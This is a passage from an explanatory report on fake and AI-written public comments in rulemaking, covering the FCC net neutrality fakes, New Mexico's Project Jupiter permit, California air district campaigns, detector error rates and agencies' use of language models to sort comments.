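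Business and free-market groups also criticized the proposal. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a technology industry group, explained that its members adjust facial recognition systems to work equally well on black and white faces. In that case, reducing bias makes the system more accurate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but urged the agency to be cautious about its own powers. Sayyed (2026) supported part of the proposal, including its statement that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception.

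State governments also had an interest, since the proposal concerned their laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. All these commenters publicised their letters, and commenters who did not may have held different views. The FTC's docket listed 40 comments on 20 July, but many organisations, including most of those above, filed on the final day.

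By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have issued a final statement. It may be reconsidering or just slow. If it adopts the proposal, it can lawfully leave the objection about neutral models unanswered.

The clearest change so far is that the FTC asked for comments at all, though TechFreedom's letter may have had little to do with it. The FTC has often sought comments on guidance that did not require them. Asking was also in its own interest, because courts tend to take an agency's interpretation more seriously when the public has had a chance to criticise it.

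TechFreedom's letter gives an example of what public comments can change. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department published draft guidelines on mergers, and the law professor Herbert Hovenkamp objected that they relied too much on court decisions from the 1960s and 1970s. The final guidelines cited several newer cases. This was probably an improvement, as TechFreedom says, but the agencies added the cases to support their existing arguments. They may have become better prepared for court without changing their merger policy.

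### How do these cases differ from older US findings?

Businesses sent most of the comments on the EPA's air-toxics rules and in the Yackees' sample, but only 12 to 30 percent of the written responses in the three consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared. This is probably partly because these governments asked broad questions about AI, which people can answer without technical knowledge of an industry. A narrower proposal, such as a rule on how to test hiring software, might draw comments mostly from vendors, employers and their lawyers.

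Groups that send a smaller share of the letters also don't necessarily have less influence. In California, the business groups got a narrower definition, though they wanted more. The EPA's air-toxics proposals mostly moved in industry's favour too.

AI also divides industries in a way that many pollution rules don't. In Britain, publishers and musicians opposed a plan that would have helped AI developers. In the FTC's docket, a technology industry group and several civil rights groups rejected the agency's view of bias. The Yackees' results suggest that business does better when nobody argues the other side, so officials may find it easier to resist an AI company when another industry opposes it. But the public may not benefit much if the final policy is a compromise between record labels and software companies.

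The British campaign seems to have achieved more than most American letter campaigns, perhaps because of who had to approve the plan. The EPA can issue a rule under its existing powers without a vote in Congress, so its staff can set aside 900,000 letters that contain no new argument. The UK government needed Parliament's approval to change copyright law. Members of the Commons face re-election, and a campaign that can produce 10,000 survey responses can also fill their inboxes.

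In all four cases, politicians were involved from outside the comment process: Newsom in both Californian ones, Parliament in Britain and Trump at the FTC. That makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the comments, and four cases are too few for the statistical comparisons that researchers have made with hundreds of US rules. California's privacy rules might still allow a test, because the agency has to respond to each objection. A researcher could separate the provisions that the governor and legislators criticised from those that only commenters criticised. If the agency changed many provisions in the second group in the direction commenters asked for, political pressure would be a much weaker explanation.

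## How do fake comments get into the record, and what harm do they do?

Agencies rarely check that the person named on a comment sent it. The APA does not require commenters to prove who they are, and Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, so anyone can file one under a false name. The filer may invent the name or use a real person's without their knowledge, in which case the comment is falsely attributed. News reports tend to call both kinds "fake".

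### How 18 million fakes reached the FCC

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and internet companies, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster service (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, published an investigation that found about 18 million of them were fake.

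Internet providers paid for roughly 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported the repeal. Their coalition, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million generating and submitting them, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

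The coalition hired six lead generators, which are firms that collect people's contact details for advertisers. The plan was to offer people prizes, such as gift cards, and ask them to put their names to a comment. This might have drawn many people who cared more about the prizes than about internet rules, but they would have agreed to have their names used. The firms fabricated that agreement instead.

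BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how one advertising company took the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people for fake comments to the FCC from records that thieves had stolen and put online in 2016. For about 100,000 more comments, the company reused details it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). But the office also found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. They had little reason to look closely, because the coalition wanted a large number of comments and everyone higher up could assume that somebody else had asked for permission. A lead generator, meanwhile, could supply names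 far more cheaply by copying a list than by persuading people.

Fake comments on the other side cost much less. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a college student in California apparently filed about 7.7 million of the 9.3 million fakes that supported keeping the rules. The student used automated software and made-up names, so needed no budget or stolen list. Both methods predate today's language models, although campaigns in California have since used AI tools.

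### Did the fakes bury the useful comments?

An agency that receives 18 million fake comments might miss the few hundred comments that contain information it needs. *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* (Handan-Nader, 2022) tested whether this happened at the FCC. According to Stanford RegLab, a research group that published the data, the comments came from the FCC's filing system in early 2019, and the dataset records which ones the agency cited in its final order.

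Running a neural network on every comment would have taken a lot of computing power, so Handan-Nader combined a language model with a fast search algorithm. The published data supports searches with one such algorithm, BM25. It ranks a document higher if the search terms appear in it often, especially terms that are rare in other documents. A letter that only demands a free internet would rank low in a search for terms about investment in networks.

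Handan-Nader found that the FCC was able to cite much of the relevant information by relying on interest groups, as regulators have long done, even though fake comments outnumbered the others three to one. The study covers nearly 24 million comments, slightly more than the usual figure of 22 million. The ratio fits James's findings, since 18 million fakes would leave about 6 million other comments.

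The result is reassuring about trade associations and national charities, whose lawyers the FCC already knew, but less so about individuals. A rural doctor who explained how slow connections affected her patients, but belonged to no organisation, would have been much easier to miss. The FCC might have overlooked her even without fake comments, because an agency that receives millions of genuine form letters also has reason to turn to the groups it knows. The study has no version of the docket without fakes for comparison.

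It also measures citations, and agencies often cite comments without doing what the commenters ask. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent parts of it back to the FCC, partly because the agency had not properly addressed public safety concerns that local officials had raised in the docket. There is no sign that fake comments had hidden those concerns, so the FCC seems to have had the information and failed to respond to it.

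Net neutrality was an unusually well-known issue, with experienced lawyers on both sides. Fake comments might do more damage in a rulemaking on hiring software if the only person to spot a flaw in the test was an engineer writing alone.

### New Mexico's data centre permit

A smaller case in 2026 concerned Project Jupiter, a $165 billion AI data centre under construction in southern New Mexico that Oracle and OpenAI are expected to use. Its developers asked the state's Environment Department for an air quality permit to power it with fuel cells running on natural gas. Their own documents showed that the site would emit more greenhouse gases than the state's two largest cities, Albuquerque and Las Cruces, combined.

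Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, interviewed three people who had met canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts at petrol stations or outside grocery shops. All three remembered saying they were sceptical of the project or opposed to it. The canvassers then asked for their email addresses, supposedly to send more information. Soon afterwards, each received an email thanking them for commenting on the department's website. The comment was a form letter urging the state to approve the project.

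Oracle denied any wrongdoing and said it trained its canvassers to submit comments only for residents who chose to take part. In Oracle's *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), a vice president said the disputed comments the company had finished checking were genuine and came from residents who shared a name with someone else. Other cases still needed investigation. Shared names may explain some complaints, but not why the three residents received thank-you emails at their own addresses. The company also pointed out that its campaign website had forwarded hundreds of comments against the project.

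Canvassers were probably not the only source of the problem. State Representative Cristina Parajón told Source NM, a local news site, that she had never spoken to a canvasser, but someone had filed a comment in her name using an official legislative email address. In a similar dispute in 2023, Ohio residents said their names had been used without permission on letters supporting oil and gas drilling under state parks.

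New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation in July, Salas reported in *NMDOJ to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments* (2026). A month later, the Environment Department changed its comment website so that anyone who gives an email address with a comment gets an automatic message asking them to confirm the comment or report that they did not authorise it. By then, people had reported about 42 of more than 17,500 comments as possibly fraudulent, according to the department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026).

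That is about one comment in 400, which is likely an undercount. The three residents found out because whoever filed the letters used their real email addresses. Someone whose name appeared beside a made-up address would have received nothing. The new confirmation message has the same weakness, since it goes to whatever address the filer typed in.

Torrez's office then analysed all 17,419 comments in its count and set out the results in a letter on 14 October, which Bowling described in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (2026). The letter described several suspicious patterns, most of which could have more than one cause. The explanations in this table are possibilities, and Torrez did not choose between them:

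| Pattern in the comments | Possible honest explanation | Possible dishonest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Between 10,000 and 10,600 copies of one supportive letter, from about 9,000 internet addresses | Supporters used the form on the project's website | Someone entered other people's names and disguised where the letters came from |
| Out-of-state phone numbers on most of those letters | People moved and kept their mobile numbers, or lived elsewhere | The names and numbers came from a marketing list |
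| About 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, from 17 internet addresses | Campaign groups forwarded their members' letters through a few computers | A few people wrote under thousands of names |
| 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, all from one computer | An assistant filed some of them with permission | Someone impersonated the officials |

The last row is the clearest evidence of fake comments, because several of the officials told Torrez's office that they had not written or authorised them. The other patterns show that organisations or software handled most of the docket, but a union or an environmental group can lawfully organise thousands of letters. Counting letters per internet address is a poor way to tell lawful campaigns from fake comments. Letters against the permit had the higher average, about 276 per address, but the residents who complained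 to Bowling had found their names on letters supporting it.

Torrez wrote that the letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment" or what anyone intended. It did conclude that a "substantial share" of the comments had not come from members of the public acting on their own. Torrez asked the department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified and keep the technical records. Torrez also asked it to consider opening a new comment period if those records could not settle the matter.

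The permit was still undecided in the autumn. A hearing officer scheduled a public hearing to begin on 7 December, with the first day reserved for public comments, according to Bowling's *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December* (2026). In early November the state and the developers asked to delay it, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Torrez's office had said in October that its review was continuing and might extend to possible crimes.

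### Who gets hurt?

Fake comments could harm the people they impersonate, the decision, the agency's staff, anyone who uses the docket to judge public opinion, and trust in the process. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

The harm is greatest for the people impersonated. The FCC campaign misused the identities of millions of people, including two US senators, who told the agency's chairman that the comments filed in their names expressed views they did not hold. A comment can stay on a public website for years, where an employer or a neighbour can find it. An elected official may appear to support a project that most of her voters oppose. Many victims will never find out, and those who do may struggle to learn who was responsible.

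New York made some of the firms pay. In 2023, three more companies agreed to pay a total of $615,000, bringing the settlements to just over $5 million (Insurance Journal, 2023), or about 60 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. That is slightly more than the industry spent on the comments, but the contractors paid it, not the coalition that hired them.

There is little evidence that fake comments changed what the FCC decided. Its chairman had proposed the repeal and had a majority for it, and the FCC stated in its final order that it had not relied on the identical letters that simply expressed support or opposition. If an agency treats fifty thousand copies of a letter as one argument, receiving eight million copies should not have much effect on its decision.

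A single fake with invented evidence might do more to change a decision. Suppose somebody sends the Department of Labor made-up results from a test of hiring software and signs them with a respected engineer's name. The Department might base a cost estimate on the results, partly because of the name. The fakes at the FCC and in New Mexico were mostly form letters, so we can't learn much from them about how often this happens or whether agencies would catch it.

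New Mexico shows that the number of comments can matter even when comments are not votes. Earlier in 2026 the environment secretary, James Kenney, approved a public hearing on the project's permits and said that more than 7,000 comments had shown enough public interest to hold one, according to Source NM. Torrez therefore wanted the hearing officer to rule on whether the flagged comments should count towards "significant public interest". A fake letter in favour of the permit would add to that total as much as one against it, so anyone who filed such letters to speed up approval may have helped the project's opponents get a hearing. But legislators had also asked for a hearing, so it might have happened with far fewer comments.

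Fake comments take up staff time, but how much is hard to estimate. Even when most letters are nearly identical, staff still have to process them and put them online, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) explains. Genuine mass comments require the same work, and de-duplication software does much of the sorting. Fakes add other work, such as answering complaints, preserving records and deciding whether to remove a comment. *Bots, Fake Comments, and E-Rulemaking* (2022), which draws on interviews with 32 rule writers and managers at the EPA, concludes that the 2002 law behind online rulemaking was written without bots in mind and gives agencies too little guidance on them. None of this evidence measures the hours lost. If New Mexico has to reopen its comment period, the delay could easily be a greater burden on everyone involved than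 the extra reading was.

Fake comments do much clearer harm to the docket as a guide to public opinion. At the FCC, about 52 percent of the fakes opposed repeal and 48 percent supported it, so they would have pulled any total towards an even split, whatever the genuine commenters thought. Handan-Nader concludes more cautiously that fakes may have distorted the information regulators got from mass comment campaigns about how many people had mobilised.

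In New Mexico, whether most comments support the permit depends on which ones you count. Copies of a single letter supporting it make up about 60 percent of the docket. Most of the other comments probably oppose it. Leaving out both the copies and the 4,700 comments from 17 internet addresses leaves fewer than 3,000, if the two groups do not overlap. Torrez wrote that a number of the comments could not be read as a measure of public opinion until someone had verified the record.

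Such totals were never a good measure of opinion, so fake comments do little harm to an agency that looks only for arguments. They may do more harm to organisations that run honest campaigns. A union gathers 30,000 real signatures partly to impress legislators and the press, and an opponent can now dismiss them by pointing to the fake comments sent to the FCC. Oracle made a similar complaint from the other side when it said that isolated misconduct should not overshadow the thousands of residents who had taken part honestly.

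Loss of public trust is the harm people mention most readily, but it has the weakest evidence. Dawn Martinez, one of the residents whose name appeared on a letter, asked Bowling, "Who knows how many of these comments they've submitted aren't right?" Her question is reasonable, but she is one person, and she was mainly angry at the canvasser who had misled her. To find out whether fake comments discourage people from commenting, researchers would need to survey residents before and after a scandal like this one, or compare later dockets in places with and without one.

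## What changes when language models write the comments?

Researchers could recognise many of the fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 from their wording alone. One campaign of 1.3 million comments built its sentences from slots, each filled from a short list of interchangeable phrases. Weiss shows in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that a sentence with eight slots and three phrases for each has 6,561 versions. But the same few phrases recur across those versions, so an analyst can reconstruct the lists. A language model can write a new letter each time without using such lists.

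### An experiment on a Medicaid docket

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a program could fill a federal docket with letters like that. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, and a government website was taking comments on the request. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments from earlier dockets and had a bot submit the comments it generated.

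The bot filed 1,001 comments in four days. Weiss stopped it when its comments accounted for 55.3 percent of the 1,810 total, and then withdrew them. Many were relevant to Idaho's request and discussed how many people would lose coverage and what the change would cost. Some described personal experiences that the model had invented.

Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited online, to sort comments into human-written and machine-written. Even after practising on easier examples, they classified the bot's comments correctly only 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and people have not become much better at recognising machine-written text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which people were right 50 to 55 percent of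 the time.

The experiment showed that a bot could get comments into the record and that ordinary readers would not notice a bot had written them. It did not test whether the comments would have misled Medicaid's staff, who know the programme and can check claims about it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) tried ChatGPT on a comment and concluded that the tool seemed unlikely to cause new kinds of problems, given agencies' existing safeguards.

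Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the same period, describes some of those safeguards. Regulations.gov requires people using its web form to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Organisations that submit comments in bulk use a separate channel, with a limit of 500 comments an hour. That still allows 12,000 a day, so the limit does more to keep the website running than to reduce the number of comments.

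### Two campaigns in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

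A Los Angeles Times investigation, published in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

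The district's staff had become suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Only five answered, of whom two said they had sent the email and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, who said they had sent nothing (QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026)).

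Five answers, three of them denials, can't tell you much about 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of people who had not agreed could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, because someone who has just learned that a stranger used her name has more reason to reply than someone who sent the email and forgot about it. But a person whose email address the sender had invented would never have heard from the district. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

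CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that it had not used AI tools in this campaign, though it does offer them to clients. According to QOSHE, a supporter answers questions, such as how a tax increase would affect her budget, and the product turns her answers into an email.

The emails may well have affected the vote, and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly did. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), whose author watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". But Klink says that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost. The area's top federal prosecutor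 had also threatened to sue the district over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink has said CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have an obvious reason to credit their own campaigns.

The second case became public in March 2026, when Bay Area residents denied, in the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*, that they had sent emails carrying their names. The emails had gone privately to board members of the region's air district and asked for more study of the economic effects of its rules. The Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by a business association called the Bay Area Council, had sent them through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The newspaper confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the named person's consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call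 for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, goes further and treats all 85 emails as not really from residents. That may be true, but 10 confirmed cases do not establish it. Green also found that Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The payment is weak evidence that Chevron paid for the emails, because the newspaper had already reported on them by then.

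On 4 November 2026 the district's board delayed its ban on new gas water heaters that emit nitrogen oxides until January 2028, a year later than planned, and exempted low-income owners and homes where an electric heater would be hard to install (Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026)). The disputed emails had been in the news for months by then, so they seem unlikely to have fooled the board into the delay. The exemptions address real problems that a landlord or a plumber could have raised at any meeting.

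### Missing consent or machine-written text?

News reports and campaigners often call these "AI campaigns", but the public evidence is almost all about consent:

| Case | Evidence that AI wrote the text | Evidence that people did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| South Coast | The platform offers AI writing tools; its chief executive says this campaign did not use them | Three of the five people who answered the district, and four whom a campaigner reached |
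| Bay Area | The platform advertises AI | At least 10 of 85 emails |
| New Mexico data centre | None; about 60 percent of the comments were copies of one letter | Several residents and officials |

Bowling reports that many of the copied letters in New Mexico matched a list of supporters from the project's website, which offers visitors a ready-made letter to send. Whoever misused people's names there did not need a language model. Takemura reports that CiviClick has faced similar complaints in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not written them.

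An agency can find out whether people consented by asking those named, if enough of them answer, but an investigator would probably need the platform's records to find out who wrote the text. California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate both campaigns (Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026)). The campaigns would look much more like an ordinary letter drive if the investigation showed that every resident had agreed to send an AI-written email. Signing other people's names without their consent would be just as serious a fraud if people had typed every word by hand.

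### Why rewording defeats de-duplication

AI writing can make it harder to group letters that make the same point, even when everyone has agreed to its use. De-duplication software looks for short sequences of words that letters share, but a language model can write the same point in different words each time. For example, "Employers should test hiring software every year" and "Companies ought to check their recruitment tools annually" have no three-word sequence in common.

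Suppose the union from the earlier example asks 30,000 members to support the Department of Labor's hiring rule, but this time a language model writes a different letter for each member. Two of these letters might overlap by less than one percent, the same as two letters from strangers, so the software treats all 30,000 as original. Lowering the threshold won't help, because any threshold low enough to group the union's letters would put the whole docket into one group.

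That takes staff about five minutes per comment, according to PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a presentation by a US national laboratory that builds software for sorting comments. At that rate, 30,000 letters would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work, whereas if the letters were identical, staff could read one copy.

The union gains no legal advantage from the extra versions, but an opponent of a rule might only want to delay it. Brookings warns that varied letters could appeal to "advocates looking to gum up the works".

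Rewording also makes existing campaigns harder to count. In *DOCKET*, software sorted 10.8 million comments from Regulations.gov into 7.9 million groups, and 98.7 percent of the groups contained only one comment. These single comments may not all have been written independently. Spangher and colleagues point out that some campaigns now vary their sentences and swap in synonyms, so the software counts their letters as separate comments. They did not try to find these campaigns or flag text from language models, and they call detecting reworded campaigns an open research problem.

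### How common are machine-written comments?

In two recent FCC dockets, hardly any comments seem to have come from a machine. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes what happened when researchers ran all 144 comments through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, with the other 11 in between. (The article itself was written by Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, as a joke.)

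One of the mixed comments came from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the opening sections, which covered subjects such as foreign ownership. Most of the later sections, on more routine matters such as how satellite operators should report their positions, scored above 50 percent. The company's lawyers probably wrote the parts they cared most about and had a model help with the rest.

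These dockets were about telephone networks and satellite licensing, and mostly attracted companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. They are very unlikely places for a mass campaign of AI-written letters, since a campaign that wants to look like public opinion needs a subject the public has heard of. The share of AI-written comments can be far higher elsewhere. One seller of detection software flagged about 30 percent of several hundred comments to the Department of Education on student aid as AI-written, although the company benefits if people think they need its product.

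Other reports say the number of comments has grown but give no figures. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from June that energy projects and green regulations have drawn large numbers of comments, often written with automation and AI. PNNL's presentation also says that the public's use of AI increases the number of comments.

The evidence is better for other kinds of writing. Suvanto and colleagues trained a program on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of the same texts. When they ran it on newer documents, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onwards. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* and its accompanying data show that about 9 percent of .com pages had significant signs of AI writing or editing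 at the start of 2026, compared with under 1 percent of .gov pages. People probably use models to write comments too, though how much surely depends on the docket.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose the Department of Labor receives 10,000 comments on its hiring rule, and 5 percent are machine-written. It buys a detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human ones. The detector flags 450 of the 500 machine-written comments and 190 of the 9,500 human comments. About 30 percent of the 640 flagged comments were therefore written by people.

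The result depends heavily on how many machine-written comments there are:

| Share that is machine-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. At those rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 2.2 percent of comments are machine-written, because wrongly flagging even a small share of thousands of human-written comments produces more flags than the few machine-written comments do.

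These rates are invented, but the 2 percent is realistic. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of a journal's articles each month before AI writing tools became popular. In the Pew Research Center data, a detector flagged 0.4 percent of .gov pages and 1.1 percent of .com pages from January 2021. Nearly all of those flags must have been mistakes, since ChatGPT came out almost two years later.

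This makes the FCC result even harder to interpret. If a detector wrongly flags 1 or 2 percent of human comments, it will flag one to three out of 144 even if nobody used AI. The two "fully AI-generated" comments could both be false alarms, and the detector might also have missed comments that were AI-generated.

Detectors are more useful for estimating a total than for judging a single comment, because the Department can correct a total for known errors. In the 5 percent example, the detector flags 6.4 percent of the docket. Subtracting the 2 percent false-alarm rate leaves 4.4. Dividing that by 0.88, the gap between the detector's 90 percent catch rate and its 2 percent false-alarm rate, gives the true 5 percent. But the Department would need to know the error rates for the kinds of comments it receives. Suvanto and colleagues note that detectors make more mistakes on short texts, and most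 letters from individuals are short.

Suvanto and colleagues also cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language. These people may already have particular trouble getting an agency's attention. A detector could wrongly flag an immigrant's own account of being rejected by hiring software as machine-written, while missing a letter from a lobbyist who had told a model to vary its style.

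Even correctly flagging a comment as written by a language model may be of little use, because a recruiter who uses a model to put her views into better English is still entitled to comment. Brookings considers whether staff might read flagged comments more sceptically, but doubts this would be reasonable or fair.

### What do models say about a rule?

A model that polishes a recruiter's letter starts with her views, but if a campaign only asks a model to comment on a rule, the model supplies the arguments too. Spangher and colleagues built DOCKETBench to test how closely those arguments match what people said. They gave models the proposed rules from 558 federal dockets, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 claims from real comments.

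The study tested five models: OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made about the same rule. The models did much better on style and ways of framing an argument, where 65 to 82 percent matched those of real commenters. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

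The researchers also checked whose side the models took. When a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing, they either agreed or disagreed. The percentages show how often the model agreed with each group:

| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| gpt-5-mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
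| gpt-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

*DOCKET* reports that unions are also unpopular with other human commenters, but the models agreed with unions even less. One reason may be that about three-quarters of the unions' claims in this test were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. The gap between unions and the most favoured group was smallest for gpt-5, the strongest of the five models, so it may shrink further in newer models.

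The models' comments were also cautious. About 86 percent of gpt-5-mini's claims recommended modifying a proposal, compared with 44 percent of people's, and only 5 percent opposed one, compared with 30 percent of people's. About 60 percent of gpt-5-mini's claims were about procedure, and fewer than 1 percent drew on experience.

Telling a model to write as a union member changed the side it took more than the arguments it made. Giving gpt-5 relevant facts from other dockets worked better, raising its share of matching claims from 18 to 25 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions.

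A low match is not always a fault, since an agency may learn most from a point nobody else has raised. DOCKETBench gives models only the proposal and, sometimes, a role or some background facts. It does not test what happens when people ask a model to help them express their own views.

### Can a model replace an expensive lawyer?

That kind of help could matter a lot to people who cannot hire a lawyer. Someone can tell a model that fireworks frighten small children and pets, to use Brookings' example, and ask it to turn this into a comment supporting a safety rule. Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper* already offers an AI drafter on the page of each open regulation, where users describe their concern and get help writing a substantive comment.

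The evidence that language models would give people more influence is indirect. If technical skill explains much of richer companies' success, as Carpenter and colleagues' results suggest, making that skill easier to get should help everyone else. But a model can't give them the test results a company has or the meetings its lawyers have with officials. Companies can use models too, as Embratel's filing suggests, so the gap in influence might not close even if every comment improves.

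A model may also improve the wrong parts of a comment. If the applicant whom the same hiring software has rejected two hundred times asks a model to comment on the rule, it may well produce a tidy page suggesting that the Department clarify its definitions, which several law firms will have suggested already. Only she knows the dates, the jobs and that the rejection messages arrived within a minute of each application. She would do better to give the model those details and ask it to connect them to the right part of the proposal, such as the provision on how often employers must test.

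CiviClick says its tool asks supporters how a policy would affect them, which could bring out facts that a form letter would leave out. Other services seem designed to produce large numbers of comments. Planning Magazine describes a British service that automatically sends a person's objection to every housing project under review. Such an objection is unlikely to include much detail about any particular project.

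Language models can invent personal experiences, as GPT-2 did for Weiss in 2019. Brookings worries that if agencies can't tell real comments from fake ones, they might start to discount them all. This would hurt individuals more than companies, because agency staff can check a trade association's data or call its lawyers. An applicant who names the employers and gives the dates at least lets the Department check her story.

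## What happens when agencies use language models to read the comments?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral towards a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, to sort comments by topic and detect their tone, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *DOCKET* counts at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments.

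An agency can't tell from a label of support or opposition what it has to answer. In the hiring example, the payroll company might support testing in general and object only that the results mean little for a firm with forty applicants. The label "supports the rule" would be accurate but leave out the objection.

Agencies may also be using models to draft replies. In October 2025 Student Defense, a legal group, sued to find out how much the government uses AI in rulemaking. It alleges that the Department of Education appears to have used AI to review and answer comments. Skerry (2026) describes the case in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

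Britain and Canada have published much more about what they do. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built a tool called Consult that finds the main themes in a set of responses and sorts each response by theme. Britain's transport department built a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute. Canada's industry ministry used four language models to sort the answers to its 2025 consultation on AI strategy, and some of the models' text went into the published summary. Microsoft Copilot helped summarise online submissions to an earlier Canadian consultation on AI in the public service, according to the Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

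### From raw comments to a summary

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains how CAT works. Suppose the Department of Labor used it on 5,000 comments about the hiring rule:

1. Staff give the tool the comments, the question people were answering and some background, such as definitions of technical terms.
2. The tool splits the comments into batches and has a model list the themes in each. It does this several times with the comments in a different order, because models can overlook text in the middle of a long document.
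3. Another set of model calls merges similar themes into one list. The tool keeps a separate list of "golden insights", which are points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy.
4. Officials read a random sample of comments, then reword, merge, delete or add themes.
5. Several model calls check each comment against the approved list. A comment gets a label if most of them agree.
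6. Officials see how common each theme is, read some of the comments for quotations and write the summary.

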